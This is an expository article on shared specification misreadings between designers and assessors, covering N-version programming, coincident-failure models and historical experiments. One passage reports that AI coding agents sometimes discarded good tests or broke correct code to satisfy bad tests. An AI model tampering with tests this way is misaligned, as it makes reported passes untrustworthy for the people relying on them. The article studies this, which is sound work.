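# Shared misreading of specifications by AI designers and AI assessors

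## What a shared misreading is and why checking can miss it

A shared misreading happens when two or more readers of the same instructions, without conferring, interpret a statement in the same way, but its author meant something else. It does the most damage when one party builds a system from a specification, the document that states what the system must do, and a second party checks the result against that document. Each statement in a specification is a requirement. The designer is the person or AI model that builds the system, and the assessor is the person or AI model that judges it against the specification by tests, review or proof. AI coding tools now often fill both roles, writing a program and then the tests for it.

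Some misreadings come from carelessness, and others from a weakness in the text, such as an ambiguity or an omission. Wording is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different behaviour. An omission is a case the specification does not cover, so the reader must decide what the behaviour should be. Software engineers have argued for decades about how many of the errors shared by separate workers come from such weaknesses and how many come from the difficulty of the problem itself. This matters because a clearer specification would not prevent errors caused by the problem's difficulty, such as mistakes in geometry.

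### Why a check has to be able to disagree

An assessment is informative only if it could have had a different result. If a teacher marks an exam against a key copied from the student's own paper, the student gets full marks whatever they wrote. In software testing, the equivalent of the answer key is called an oracle, which can be a reference program or an expected value that someone worked out by hand. If the oracle and the program are based on the same wrong idea, the program passes the test, but the pass is not evidence that the idea is right.

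Checking a computation by having it done separately is an idea older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces it to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" (then people), preferably using different methods. Babbage himself wrote in 1837 of arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways on two sets of cards. If both sets used the same constants and the results agreed, one could be "quite secure" of the results. But if a constant were wrong, the results would still agree, because both sets used it. Similarly, an error in a specification that two workers share can go unnoticed when their results agree.

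N-version programming applied Lardner's advice to software. In 1975, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Avizienis began looking for a software counterpart to a hardware technique in which several identical units do the same work and the majority output is used. That technique protects against random physical faults, but copies of a program all contain the same faults. In papers of 1977 and 1978, Avizienis and Liming Chen therefore proposed that separate teams each write a program, called a version, from one specification. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. Their "fundamental conjecture" was that independent effort would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two versions.

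To protect that independence, the procedure forbids the teams to talk to each other. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which replies to one team or to all of them. The only remaining links between the teams are the documents and answers that all of them receive. Avizienis accepted that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in the specification would make related faults more likely among otherwise independent teams.

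With only two versions there is no majority, so the pair can only raise an alarm when the outputs differ. Swedish State Railways ran two programs this way for signalling around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. A designer and an assessor form the same kind of pair, as do two programs in back-to-back testing, in which engineers run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) described a common argument for this method, that engineers can run huge numbers of test cases without working out any of the right answers because they count agreement as correctness. They noted that two earlier experiments had relied on this assumption and so could have missed any error common to both versions.

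Knight and Leveson later argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that if programmers are prone to share certain errors, the people who construct test data are probably prone to them too. They offered this as an intuition and said that no data then existed to show that testing of any kind affected related faults.

### One requirement with two readings

The requirement "Close the valve if two of the three sensors read above 100 for five seconds" can be interpreted in two ways. It could mean that the same two sensors must stay above 100 for the full five seconds, or that some two sensors must be above 100 at each moment, even if the pair changes.

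The two readings agree on most inputs. If sensors 1 and 2 both stay high for five seconds, the valve closes under either one. The readings differ when sensor 2 is high for all five seconds, sensor 1 for only the first three, and sensor 3 for only the last two. Two sensors are high at every moment, but no single pair is high for all five seconds, so a program built on the first reading leaves the valve open and one built on the second closes it. Suppose the author meant the second. The designer writes the program, and the assessor works out from the same sentence what the valve should do on this input. Each may use either reading, so there are four possible outcomes.

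| Designer's reading | Assessor's reading | The valve | Expected value in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two at each moment (right) | Any two at each moment (right) | Closes | Closes | Pass, and the program is correct |
| Same two throughout (wrong) | Any two at each moment (right) | Stays open | Closes | Fail: a real error comes to light |
| Any two at each moment (right) | Same two throughout (wrong) | Closes | Stays open | Fail: a false alarm |
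| Same two throughout (wrong) | Same two throughout (wrong) | Stays open | Stays open | Pass, and the program is wrong |

If only one reader is wrong, the test fails and somebody has to find out why. A false alarm takes time to investigate and may lead the designer to "repair" a correct program to satisfy a mistaken test, but it does send people back to the sentence in the specification. If both readers are wrong in the same way, the test passes because its expected value is itself the wrong behaviour. The assessor can't tell this pass from the one in the top row by looking at the test result.

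The procedures that engineers use to trace faults to the specification also miss shared misreadings. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that write tests from specifications, includes instructions for deciding what caused a test to fail. The options include a test that misread a sentence, a specification that is missing or ambiguous on the point, and a specification that contradicts the reference behaviour. But these instructions apply only to failed tests, and when a program and a test agree on the wrong behaviour, the test passes.

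Methods in which an AI model generates both programs and tests must also account for wrong programs passing wrong tests. *BACE* (2026), one such method, treats each test result as a noisy signal and assigns a separate probability to this outcome, which it calls a "coincidental pass". The name fits when the errors are unrelated, but the pass is hardly a coincidence when both errors come from misreading the same sentence of the specification.

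The table assumes that the assessor tries the input on which the sensors change over. An assessor who read the requirement correctly but tested only with sensors 1 and 2 high throughout would also approve the faulty program. This incomplete testing looks like a shared misreading from outside, and it is common in studies of AI-written tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), where an AI agent writes both the program and its tests, most of the failed cases were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed tests the researchers had held back. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to keep bad code.

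In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one AI model write a plan, a program and tests for each of 30 data-table tasks. They call a mistake that survives revision across all three "interpretive lock-in". After the most elaborate round of revision, all 30 programs passed their own tests and none matched the reference output. This overstates how badly the programs did, because in 18 of the 30 the main mismatch was in column names or number precision that the reference fixed but the prompt did not state. Of 52 requirements that the passing programs violated, 24 had no test, 11 had a test that adopted the program's own column layout, and only one had a test that repeated the program's incorrect logic. These labels are exploratory, because the researchers did not keep the independent judgements needed to measure their agreement. Still, a wrong program that passes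 its tests is weak evidence of a shared misreading until someone has checked what the tests contain.

### Five causes of coincident failure

A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions give a wrong output on the same input. Engineers call it a common-mode fault when one cause makes supposedly separate versions or checks fail together. A shared misreading is one such cause, and it is easy to confuse with four others that need different treatment. Clarification means settling what a requirement means by asking its author, rewriting it or adding an agreed example, and it should remove only some of these causes.

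A requirement can be wrong even when everyone reads it correctly. Suppose the equipment is unsafe above 90 and the author wrote 100. Careful designers will build to 100, and careful assessors will test for 100. If asked what the requirement means, the author will also say 100, unless the question prompts second thoughts. Comparison can catch such an error only if there are two independent versions of the specification. Knight and Leveson pointed to a project that wrote two specifications separately in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. They contrasted it with an experiment that used three specifications in different notations, all written by the same person and so independent only in syntax.

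In the valve case, the shared misreading comes from an ambiguity, which can be settled by asking the specification's author whether the pair of sensors may change, or by agreeing on one example in which the sensors change over. Current AI models have also misread an ambiguity in the same way. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 working programs from the specification that Knight and Leveson had used, for a missile-interceptor decision based on radar points. Some of its conditions concern the angle that three points form. The researchers think the text leaves open whether to test the interior angle, which runs from 0 to π, or to use the complementary angle, which can run up to 2π. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but all the programs had to use a supplied function that compares numbers with limited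 precision, so the methods give different answers very close to the threshold. Failing programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used the method that the reference program did not.

Two readers can also fill the same gap in the same way. The valve requirement does not cover a sensor that stops sending data. A designer and an assessor may both treat the missing reading as "not above 100" because that is what the simplest code does, while the author would have wanted a dead sensor to count as high. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, names incompleteness and ambiguity as the major deficiencies that led programmers in the early experiments to make wrong, and potentially shared, design choices. Clarification can remove this cause too, but somebody first has to notice the gap, and there is no sentence on the page to puzzle over as there is with an ambiguity.

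Some problems are hard however clearly the author states them. The interceptor program has to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check the angle they form, which is zero if the two outer points are on the same side of the vertex and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one of Knight and Leveson's 27 student programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The agents in the study by Ron and colleagues had trouble determining whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of their programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle, whose diameter is the longest side, also contains the points, so these programs rejected points that fit. The wording didn't mislead anyone in either case. An agreed example might have helped, but only if its author had thought of the difficult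 case. Each of Knight and Leveson's programmers had 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass 200 acceptance tests, but neither the examples nor the tests eliminated the 180-degree fault.

The last cause is different faults that produce failures on the same input, without any common mistake. For example, one programmer might misread the valve requirement and write a program that restarts its five-second count whenever the pair of high sensors changes. A second might read the requirement correctly but write code that polls the sensors one after another. When sensor 1 drops just as sensor 3 rises, that code registers only one high sensor and also restarts the count. Both programs wrongly leave the valve open, and because a valve has only two positions, two programs that are wrong at the same moment must agree. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version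 software experiment*, found cases of this sort among the 27 student programs. Apparently different logical errors led to failures that were correlated, because certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

Bishop describes two mechanisms behind such coincidences. One appeared in an inertial-guidance experiment, where two different faults in the module that detects broken sensors both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed. The other is error masking. If a program reports "yes" when any one of several conditions holds, a miscalculated condition is invisible as long as another is true. The error shows only when all the others are false, and because every version receives the same input, this happens in all of them at once. Clarifying the specification does not affect either mechanism, but it may help indirectly. In the valve example, once the first programmer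 learns what the author meant and corrects the program, the two programs disagree, which reveals the polling fault.

Sorting real failures into these five groups takes judgement, and competent people have sorted nearly identical failures differently. Four of Knight and Leveson's programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines goes wrong in borderline cases because the comparison function has limited precision. The choice between interior and complementary angle goes wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and held that none of the common faults they had found involved a defect in the specification. Ron and colleagues, who used the same specification verbatim, called the fault in choosing between angles an ambiguity. Any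 estimate of the share of common errors caused by unclear wording therefore depends partly on who sorted them.

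## What a second reader of the same text can add, in numbers

If a designer and an assessor each misread 7% of requirements, multiplying the two figures gives the share that both misread, about 0.5%, only if a mistake by one has no bearing on whether the other makes it too. Engineers made the same calculation for N-version programs, and a 1985 NASA memorandum explained why the result is almost always too optimistic.

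### Why separately written versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers, each able to write a version of a program from the same specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of these versions that would give a wrong output. If six versions in ten get x wrong, θ(x) = 0.6. The chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a randomly chosen input is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

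Now pick two versions at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Over all inputs, the chance that they fail together is the average of θ², which a standard identity splits into two parts:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the independence baseline, the rate of coincident failure if the versions failed independently. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from one input to another. Because it is an average of squares, it can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur. Any variation in θ therefore raises coincident failure above the baseline.

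Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 26%. It is higher because both coins are subject to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

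Littlewood (1996) explains the result another way in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. When one version fails on an input we don't know, we learn that the input was probably difficult, such as the readings during an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, so we have reason to think the other version failed too. If we already knew the input, the first version's failure would tell us nothing about the other.

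A low failure rate does not make versions independent. Versions that each failed with probability 0.3 on every input would fail independently, but much better versions would not if their few failures fell on the same few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which no version ever fails on 99% of inputs, and the probability that a version fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 on the rest. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently.

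The difference affects how many versions to pay for. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. With that distribution, a majority vote needs seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures are assumed to be independent.

### From inputs to requirements

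Eckhardt and Lee wrote about the inputs to a program. This report applies their formula to the requirements in a specification, which they did not propose. As a precedent, Littlewood describes a similar model that Hughes published in 1987 for hardware such as pumps. In that model, operating environments take the place of inputs, and a stressful environment makes every pump of the same type more likely to fail.

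Let r be the chance that a randomly chosen reader misreads a requirement in one particular way. r depends on the readers as well as the wording, so a sentence about valves might have a high r among programmers and a low one among plant operators. A designer and an assessor who do not confer both misread the requirement this way with probability r². Over the whole specification, they share a misreading on an expected proportion E[r²] of the requirements.

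Suppose that nine requirements in ten are plain, with a probability of misreading r = 0.01, and one in ten is troublesome, with r = 0.6. These figures are invented, as are all the values of r below. One reader misreads 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9%, of the requirements. The designer and the assessor both misread 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.6%, of them. The independence baseline is the square of 6.9%, or 0.48%, so shared misreadings are more than seven times as common as they would be if the two readers' errors were independent.

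With these figures, the assessor catches 48% of the designer's misreadings, compared with the 93% it would catch if the two erred independently. The rate is lower because 87% of the designer's misreadings concern troublesome requirements, which the assessor also misreads more than half the time.

A second assessor of the same kind lowers the proportion of misreadings that all the readers share from 3.6% to 2.2%. Each further assessor multiplies the shared misreadings that remain on the troublesome requirements by 0.6, so a third lowers the figure to 1.3% and a fourth to 0.8%. If the readers' errors were independent, the figure for a designer and two assessors would be 0.03% rather than 2.2%.

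### A different kind of assessor

An assessor who has trouble with different requirements would help more. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams write by deliberately different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method has its own pattern of difficult inputs. Applied to two kinds of reader, A and B, the extended formula is:

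E[r_A × r_B] = E[r_A] × E[r_B] + Cov(r_A, r_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to misread the same requirements and negative if A tends to do well where B does badly. A negative covariance puts the pair below the independence baseline, which two readers of the same kind can never achieve on average. If A and B have identical patterns of misreading, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Littlewood calls this the worst case for readers with given overall error rates.

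Suppose the assessor comes from a kind of reader with r = 0.2 on the troublesome requirements and, like the designer, r = 0.01 on the plain ones. The joint error is then 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.2%. Three assessors of the designer's own kind would do slightly worse than this one. The gain comes from the new assessor's lower error rate on the troublesome requirements, and the two readers' errors are still far from independent. The assessor misreads 2.9% of all requirements, so independent errors would give this pair a baseline of 0.2%, and the joint error is six times that.

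The share of requirements that both readers misread would fall below the baseline only if the two kinds of reader struggled with different parts of the text. Suppose the assessor's kind had r = 0.6 on a different tenth of the requirements from the designer's kind, and 0.01 everywhere else. Each reader would still misread 6.9% of the requirements, but both would misread only 0.13%.

There is little evidence that real readers' mistakes coincide less often than they would if they were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation Littlewood and Miller calculated was positive for Knight and Leveson's student programs and negative for a second experiment, which used deliberately planted errors and which they consider rather contrived. Bishop describes pairs of faults in nuclear-protection programs that coincided much less often than the baseline, but only because any wrong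 output was a 1 from one program and a 0 from the other, so the two were never wrong together. For AI-written code, the published correlations are positive. Ron and colleagues found 429 coincident failures against an expected 115. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated majority votes achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence.

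Being different from the designer is also not enough if the assessor is unreliable. An assessor who misread every requirement with probability 0.6 would be independent of the designer, because a constant r has no covariance with the designer's probability of misreading. Yet the two would share a misreading on 4.1% of requirements, compared with 3.6% for two readers of the designer's kind. Littlewood and colleagues also warn managers choosing development methods that pairing a good method with a very different but less reliable one can be worse than using the better method twice.

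### A clearer text

Clarifying a requirement lowers r for both the designer and the assessor. Suppose a team clarifies half of the troublesome requirements, which lowers their r to 0.01, the same as for the plain ones. Then 95% of the requirements are plain and 5% are troublesome, and a designer and an assessor of the same kind share a misreading on 1.8% of all requirements.

| Arrangement | Designer misreads | All readers share the misreading | Readers disagree |
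|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor of the designer's kind | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Two assessors of the designer's kind | 6.9% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| One assessor of a different kind | 6.9% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Half the troublesome requirements clarified, one assessor of the designer's kind | 4.0% | 1.8% | 4.3% |

On these figures, using a different kind of assessor reduces the joint error most, followed by clarifying half of the troublesome requirements, then adding a second assessor of the same kind. This order depends on the inputs, since clarifying two thirds of those requirements would match the result of using a different assessor. Clarifying half and changing the assessor would together reduce the joint error to 0.6%. Clarification also leaves the fewest disagreements to investigate, whereas a second assessor of the same kind increases them by half.

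The clarification figure depends on the team knowing which requirements are likely to be misread. If the team picked the same number of requirements at random, it would mostly clarify ones that hardly anyone misreads, and the joint error would fall only from 3.6% to 3.4%.

### When the assumptions fail

These results all assume that each requirement has only one rival reading, that every disagreement is noticed, and that someone then settles it as the author intended.

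When a requirement has more than one wrong reading, two people can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the 0.6 chance of misreading each troublesome requirement divides equally between two unintended senses. The designer and the assessor then share a misreading on 1.8% of requirements and misread the text in different ways on another 1.8%. Their disagreement can show them that both are wrong, but only if they ask the specification's author instead of choosing between their own two readings. Eckhardt and Lee counted both situations as coincident errors because they had in mind critical systems, such as flight control, that might have no safe way to carry on once the versions disagreed, whereas a project that is still checking its software can stop and ask.

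Many disagreements go undetected because the tests miss the few inputs that would expose them, such as the sensor changeover in the valve example. If an assessor's tests expose only half of the disagreements, the designer's misreading survives on 5.3% of requirements with an assessor of the same kind and on 4.1% with one of a different kind. With half of the troublesome requirements clarified, it survives on 2.9%. Clarification now does better than using a different kind of assessor, because it prevents misreadings that tests might not expose. For these values of r, clarification does better once tests expose fewer than about 83% of disagreements.

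Resolving disagreements badly can cancel all the benefit of an assessor. Suppose the designer and an assessor of the same kind settle each disagreement by tossing a coin. They share a misreading on 3.6% of requirements and disagree on another 6.6%, where they choose wrongly half the time. The final error rate is 6.9%, the same as the designer's alone.

Majority voting is hardly better, since most readers get the troublesome requirements wrong. A designer and two assessors who voted would adopt the wrong reading on 6.5% of requirements, and seven voters would do so on 7.1%, more than a single reader would. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs: if 60% of the population fails on some subset of inputs, adding versions to a majority vote can make the system less reliable. Littlewood and Miller showed that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the available methods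 as evenly as possible when one correct version is enough to save the system, but they found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three voting. An assessor's lone objection is therefore most useful when the question goes to the specification's author, even if every other reader disagrees.

Another problem is that nobody knows r for a real requirement. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, object that no project could assemble the population of programs needed to estimate such quantities, and that a population average does not give the joint failure rate of a particular pair. The same objections apply to readers. A given designer and assessor either share a misreading of a sentence or they don't, and they may do much better or worse than the average for their kind. The formulas can help to compare remedies, but they can't be used to certify a particular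 check.

The most doubtful number in the comparison may be the 0.01 that clarification is supposed to achieve. It is plausible only if the wording is why 60% of readers go wrong. If they go wrong mainly because the subject is hard, or because they all approach it with the same habit, a rewrite might only reduce r from 0.6 to 0.3. The joint error after clarifying half of the troublesome requirements would then be 2.3%, slightly worse than leaving the text unchanged and adding a second assessor of the same kind.

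## The case that unclear specifications cause the shared errors

Clarifying a requirement prevents a shared misreading only if the wording causes the misreading. Bishop gave the standard argument that it usually does. In his 1995 review, he wrote that a significant proportion of the faults in the early N-version experiments were similar from one version to another, and that the specification was the major cause of these common faults. Bishop was one of the researchers on PODS, the experiment that fits his view best, so he knew some of the evidence first-hand.

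The argument's premise is that the specification is the main thing separate teams have in common. Where it omits a behaviour or describes it ambiguously, each team has to decide for itself what the behaviour should be. Usually only a few choices are plausible, so some teams will make the same wrong one without any contact with each other.

### Why specification faults outlast testing

In the KFK experiment, named after the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, programmers used one specification to write three versions of a reactor-trip program in three programming languages. Such a program shuts a reactor down when its readings become unsafe. According to Bishop, 12 of the 104 faults (12%) came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those (56%) came from the specification.

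Bishop attributes this to testing, which tends to catch design and coding faults earlier. If the final 18 faults were all among the original 104, testing removed only 2 of the 12 specification faults but 84 of the 92 others, so a specification fault was nearly ten times as likely to survive.

Misreadings of a specification are likely to survive testing more often than coding slips. A coding slip makes the program do something its programmer didn't intend, so the programmer's own tests can expose it. A program built on a misreading does what its programmer intended, and it fails a test only if whoever worked out the expected value understood the requirement correctly. That person may have had only the same text to work from. The share of errors that people blame on the specification therefore depends on when they count, and an assessor who receives a finished program should expect a higher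 share than the designer saw while writing it.

The KFK proportions cover all specification faults, including those found in only one version. Bishop adds that in ten cases two of the three versions had the same fault, which he gives as an example of how incomplete and ambiguous text leads programmers to the same wrong choice. He doesn't say that these ten cases are the ten surviving specification faults.

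### When an ambiguity divides its readers

PODS, the Project on Diverse Software, gave a simple reactor-protection problem to experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland. Quality control was good, and the researchers found no design faults when they ran the three finished programs back-to-back. All seven faults came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five were in only one version, and each of the other two appeared in two versions.

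A follow-up study supports Bishop's view with failure rates as well as fault counts. The researchers took early versions of the PODS programs, which still contained coding faults, and modified the code so they could switch on each fault separately. They measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Most of the pairs that did so more often than expected for independent faults involved the known common faults from the requirements.

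But PODS also shows that readers often interpret weak wording differently. Suppose one of the three teams, picked at random, is the designer and another is the assessor, and each fault corresponds to one requirement. On average, the designer misreads three of the seven requirements and shares 0.67 misreadings with the assessor. If the assessor's tests covered all seven requirements, they would therefore expose 78% of the designer's misreadings, even though the specification caused every one of them.

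That figure is probably too favourable, because back-to-back testing can't reveal a misreading that all three teams share. The number of such misreadings can be roughly estimated. If each team has the same chance r of misreading a weak requirement in one particular way, exactly one team goes wrong with probability 3r(1 − r)² and exactly two with probability 3r²(1 − r). The observed ratio of five to two fits r = 2/7. All three go wrong with probability r³, so for every two faults shared by a pair of teams there should be about 0.3 shared by all three. If r varies between requirements, as it surely does, the number shared by all three could be larger, and the test would hardly ever reveal a sentence that nearly everyone misreads. Seven faults are too few to settle the matter.

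### The ambiguous requirements in the NASA experiment

In 1985, NASA sponsored the largest of these early experiments to find ambiguities. Teams of two at four universities wrote twenty Pascal programs from one English specification. Each program had to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on four triangular faces, and keep doing so after some sensors failed.

*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes three stages of testing. The programs first had to pass an acceptance test of 75 cases. The researchers then added to the specification all the clarifications and amendments they had sent out during development. In the second stage, called certification, twenty new programmers debugged the programs against about 1,200 further cases. Finally, the researchers ran more than 900,000 cases of simulated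 flight.

Another report from the project, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, best supports Bishop. It lists 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were positively correlated between versions. Seven faults were similar in several versions, but most of these were trivial and would easily have been caught by proper testing of each program. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. This suggests that the specification causes the shared errors that proper testing would miss, but the evidence is only two faults.

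Vouk and McAllister probably describe two ambiguities in the most detail, one of which concerned a sensor that had already failed when its data reached the program. Fifteen of the twenty versions did not calculate the offset and certain other values for such a sensor, although the specification's author had wanted them to. The researchers blamed unclear and possibly ambiguous text, combined with the programmers' limited knowledge of navigation. A reader who doesn't know what the values are for could easily assume that a broken sensor doesn't need them.

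The effect of this misreading depended on the starting values of the programs' variables, which had nothing to do with the specification. If the computer set all variables to zero at the start, most of the affected programs wrongly reported that the whole system had failed and returned an acceleration of zero. When the researchers chose other starting values, only one program returned zero. Two programs with the same misreading could therefore return the same wrong answer on one computer but reveal the error by returning different answers on another.

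The second ambiguity was in the procedure for finding a faulty sensor. The program makes six pairwise comparisons of the four faces, and the specification apparently left open how many had to fail before the program should search for the faulty sensor. Seven versions started the search when two or three comparisons failed, and two versions when one, two or three failed. Both rules were wrong. Eleven versions used neither, so readers again interpreted the ambiguous text differently.

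The same part of the program also gives evidence that unclear wording did not cause every fault. Nineteen of the twenty versions had some fault in detecting and isolating failed sensors. Vouk and McAllister list fourteen kinds of fault there and clearly attribute only two to the ambiguity. They thought a formal specification language might have prevented those two, but that a large part, possibly most, of the subtler errors would have remained.

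### How much of the blame belongs to the specification

Vouk and McAllister sorted 26 kinds of similar fault by cause. They call a fault "similar" if it tends to produce failures at the same time as faults in other versions, so some of the 26 occurred in only one program. Communication errors, which included ambiguities, omissions, unclear passages and confusing replies to programmers' questions, were the main cause of 5 kinds. Incomplete analysis was the main cause of 11, and lack of knowledge of 10. They concluded that no single cause was dominant, but felt that poor communication between the specification's writers and the programmers had influenced a considerable number of the similar faults.

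Communication's share of the faults ranges from 19% to 57% depending on how they are counted, so supporters and critics of Bishop's view could both cite the same classification. Communication was the main cause of 19% of the kinds of fault and at least a contributing cause of 42%. Some kinds were far more common than others. Weighting each kind by the number of versions that had it after acceptance testing gives 101 occurrences, and communication was the main cause of 34% of them and at least a contributing cause of 57%.

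One of the faults counted in the 57% shows that the figure is generous. The specification explicitly required programmers to keep only 12 bits of each sensor input, and eleven versions failed to do this properly. Vouk and McAllister listed incomplete analysis as the main cause and communication as a possible secondary one. Some of the programmers may well have misread the instruction, but misreading an explicit instruction is a different problem from ambiguity, and it is less obvious how rewriting the specification would help.

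The published figures for how many versions shared a fault seem to conflict. Most of the differences come from counting at different stages or counting different things.

| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| 15 versions | The failed-sensor ambiguity after acceptance testing, in Vouk and McAllister |
| 14 versions | The most widespread similar fault in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* |
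| "As many as half" of the versions | The summary in Vouk and McAllister, which fits an error in rounding displayed numbers that ten versions had |
| 8 versions | The largest group to give the same wrong value for one output after acceptance testing, through a combination of several faults |
| 5 versions | The most widespread fault left after certification, and the figure in Bishop's comparison of experiments |

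The difference between 14 and 15 may only reflect how the analysts grouped related faults. The drop from 15 to 5 matters much more, because certification removed every specification fault, whereas acceptance testing in the KFK experiment left 10 of 12. The NASA researchers had amended the text before certification began, and they judged the outputs against a reference program they had tested and inspected at length. The new programmers therefore had better information about what the author meant, as well as many more test cases.

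Even so, some teams shared mistaken assumptions. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, found that five teams had not allowed for four of the six comparisons failing at once. Their programs went wrong in different ways. One team's program counted each failed comparison twice, once for each face, and had instructions for a total of six but none for the eight that four failures produced. Another team's program checked the comparisons in a fixed order and failed on only 3 of the 15 possible combinations of four.

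Vouk and McAllister attribute this fault mainly to lack of knowledge and secondarily to incomplete analysis. Someone more inclined to blame the specification could call it an omission and argue that the text should have warned programmers about the case. But if every case a specification fails to spell out counts as an omission, Bishop's claim becomes true almost by definition, since an author can always add another warning after seeing what went wrong.

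### One assumption among thousands of programmers

Three or twenty programs are too few to estimate how often people misread a particular requirement. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used a larger collection of programs from the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid that publishes programming problems and automatically marks the programs people submit. Most of the people who submitted programs were probably university students.

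In one problem, the program starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program has to find the longest sequence this produces from any starting number between i and j, inclusive. The specification doesn't state that i is the smaller number, but in its sample inputs, such as "1 10" and "100 200", the smaller number comes first.

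Many programmers wrote a program that counts upwards from i to j. If i is larger than j, such a program has nothing to count and typically prints 0. Van der Meulen, Bishop and Miguel Revilla, who set up the website, tested nearly 12,000 versions written in C on every pair of numbers from 1 to 50. Among the programs with the most common patterns of behaviour, 31% did not handle a first number larger than the second. The researchers regarded this as a misinterpretation of the specification by programmers who hadn't expected the second number to be smaller.

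The 31% includes repeated attempts by the same people. In a later count in the thesis, based on programmers' first serious attempts, 3,585 programs, or 26%, printed 0 in this situation. This is a rare estimate of r, the chance of one particular misreading, for a real sentence. If a designer and an assessor both came from this population, and the assessor were as likely as a programmer to make the assumption, both would make it about 7% of the time. When the designer made it, the assessor would catch the mistake 74% of the time, provided the tests included a pair with the larger number first.

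It is less clear whether the specification caused the errors. Strictly speaking, "between i and j" covers both orders, so the text was neither ambiguous nor incomplete on this point. The samples probably encouraged the assumption, and an extra sample such as "10 1" would have contradicted it. But some programmers may have known that the order could vary and forgotten to handle it. Their programs would look the same as those of programmers who had misread the text.

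A second problem from the website, on high-school physics, supports Bishop's view more firmly. In a study reprinted in the thesis, Julian Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen found that an ambiguity in the specification was a significant source of failure. After they adjusted for it, the chance that a program would fail was almost the same for every input. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, versions fail independently under that condition, so most of the tendency to fail together on this problem had come from the specification. The researchers suspected that this might hold for programs that apply one simple formula to all their inputs, but did not extend it to large programs.

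### What happened when the specification improved

If unclear specifications cause most shared errors, projects with better specifications should have fewer of them. Bishop's review includes two later experiments in which this happened. At the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. Bishop lists only two shared faults among their 93, and both came from the specification. They resulted from an illegible passage and a team's failure to act on a change to the specification, not from ambiguous wording. In the next experiment, by the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell, the researchers had tightened their procedure for handling questions and changes, and no specification fault survived acceptance testing.

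In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong repeated the NASA project, writing the sensor program from the corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compares the faults that almost the same set of test cases exposed in the two projects. Five kinds of fault appeared in both, and none of them came from the two ambiguities in the NASA specification. The proportion of teams that mishandled the 12-bit instruction fell from 11 in 20 to 4 in 34.

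Bishop's view predicts these changes, but the corrected text may not explain all of them. The Hong Kong teams had four members instead of two, wrote in C instead of Pascal and had learned programming 17 years later. Cai and colleagues suggested that some old faults, such as division by zero, had disappeared because programming courses now teach students to avoid them.

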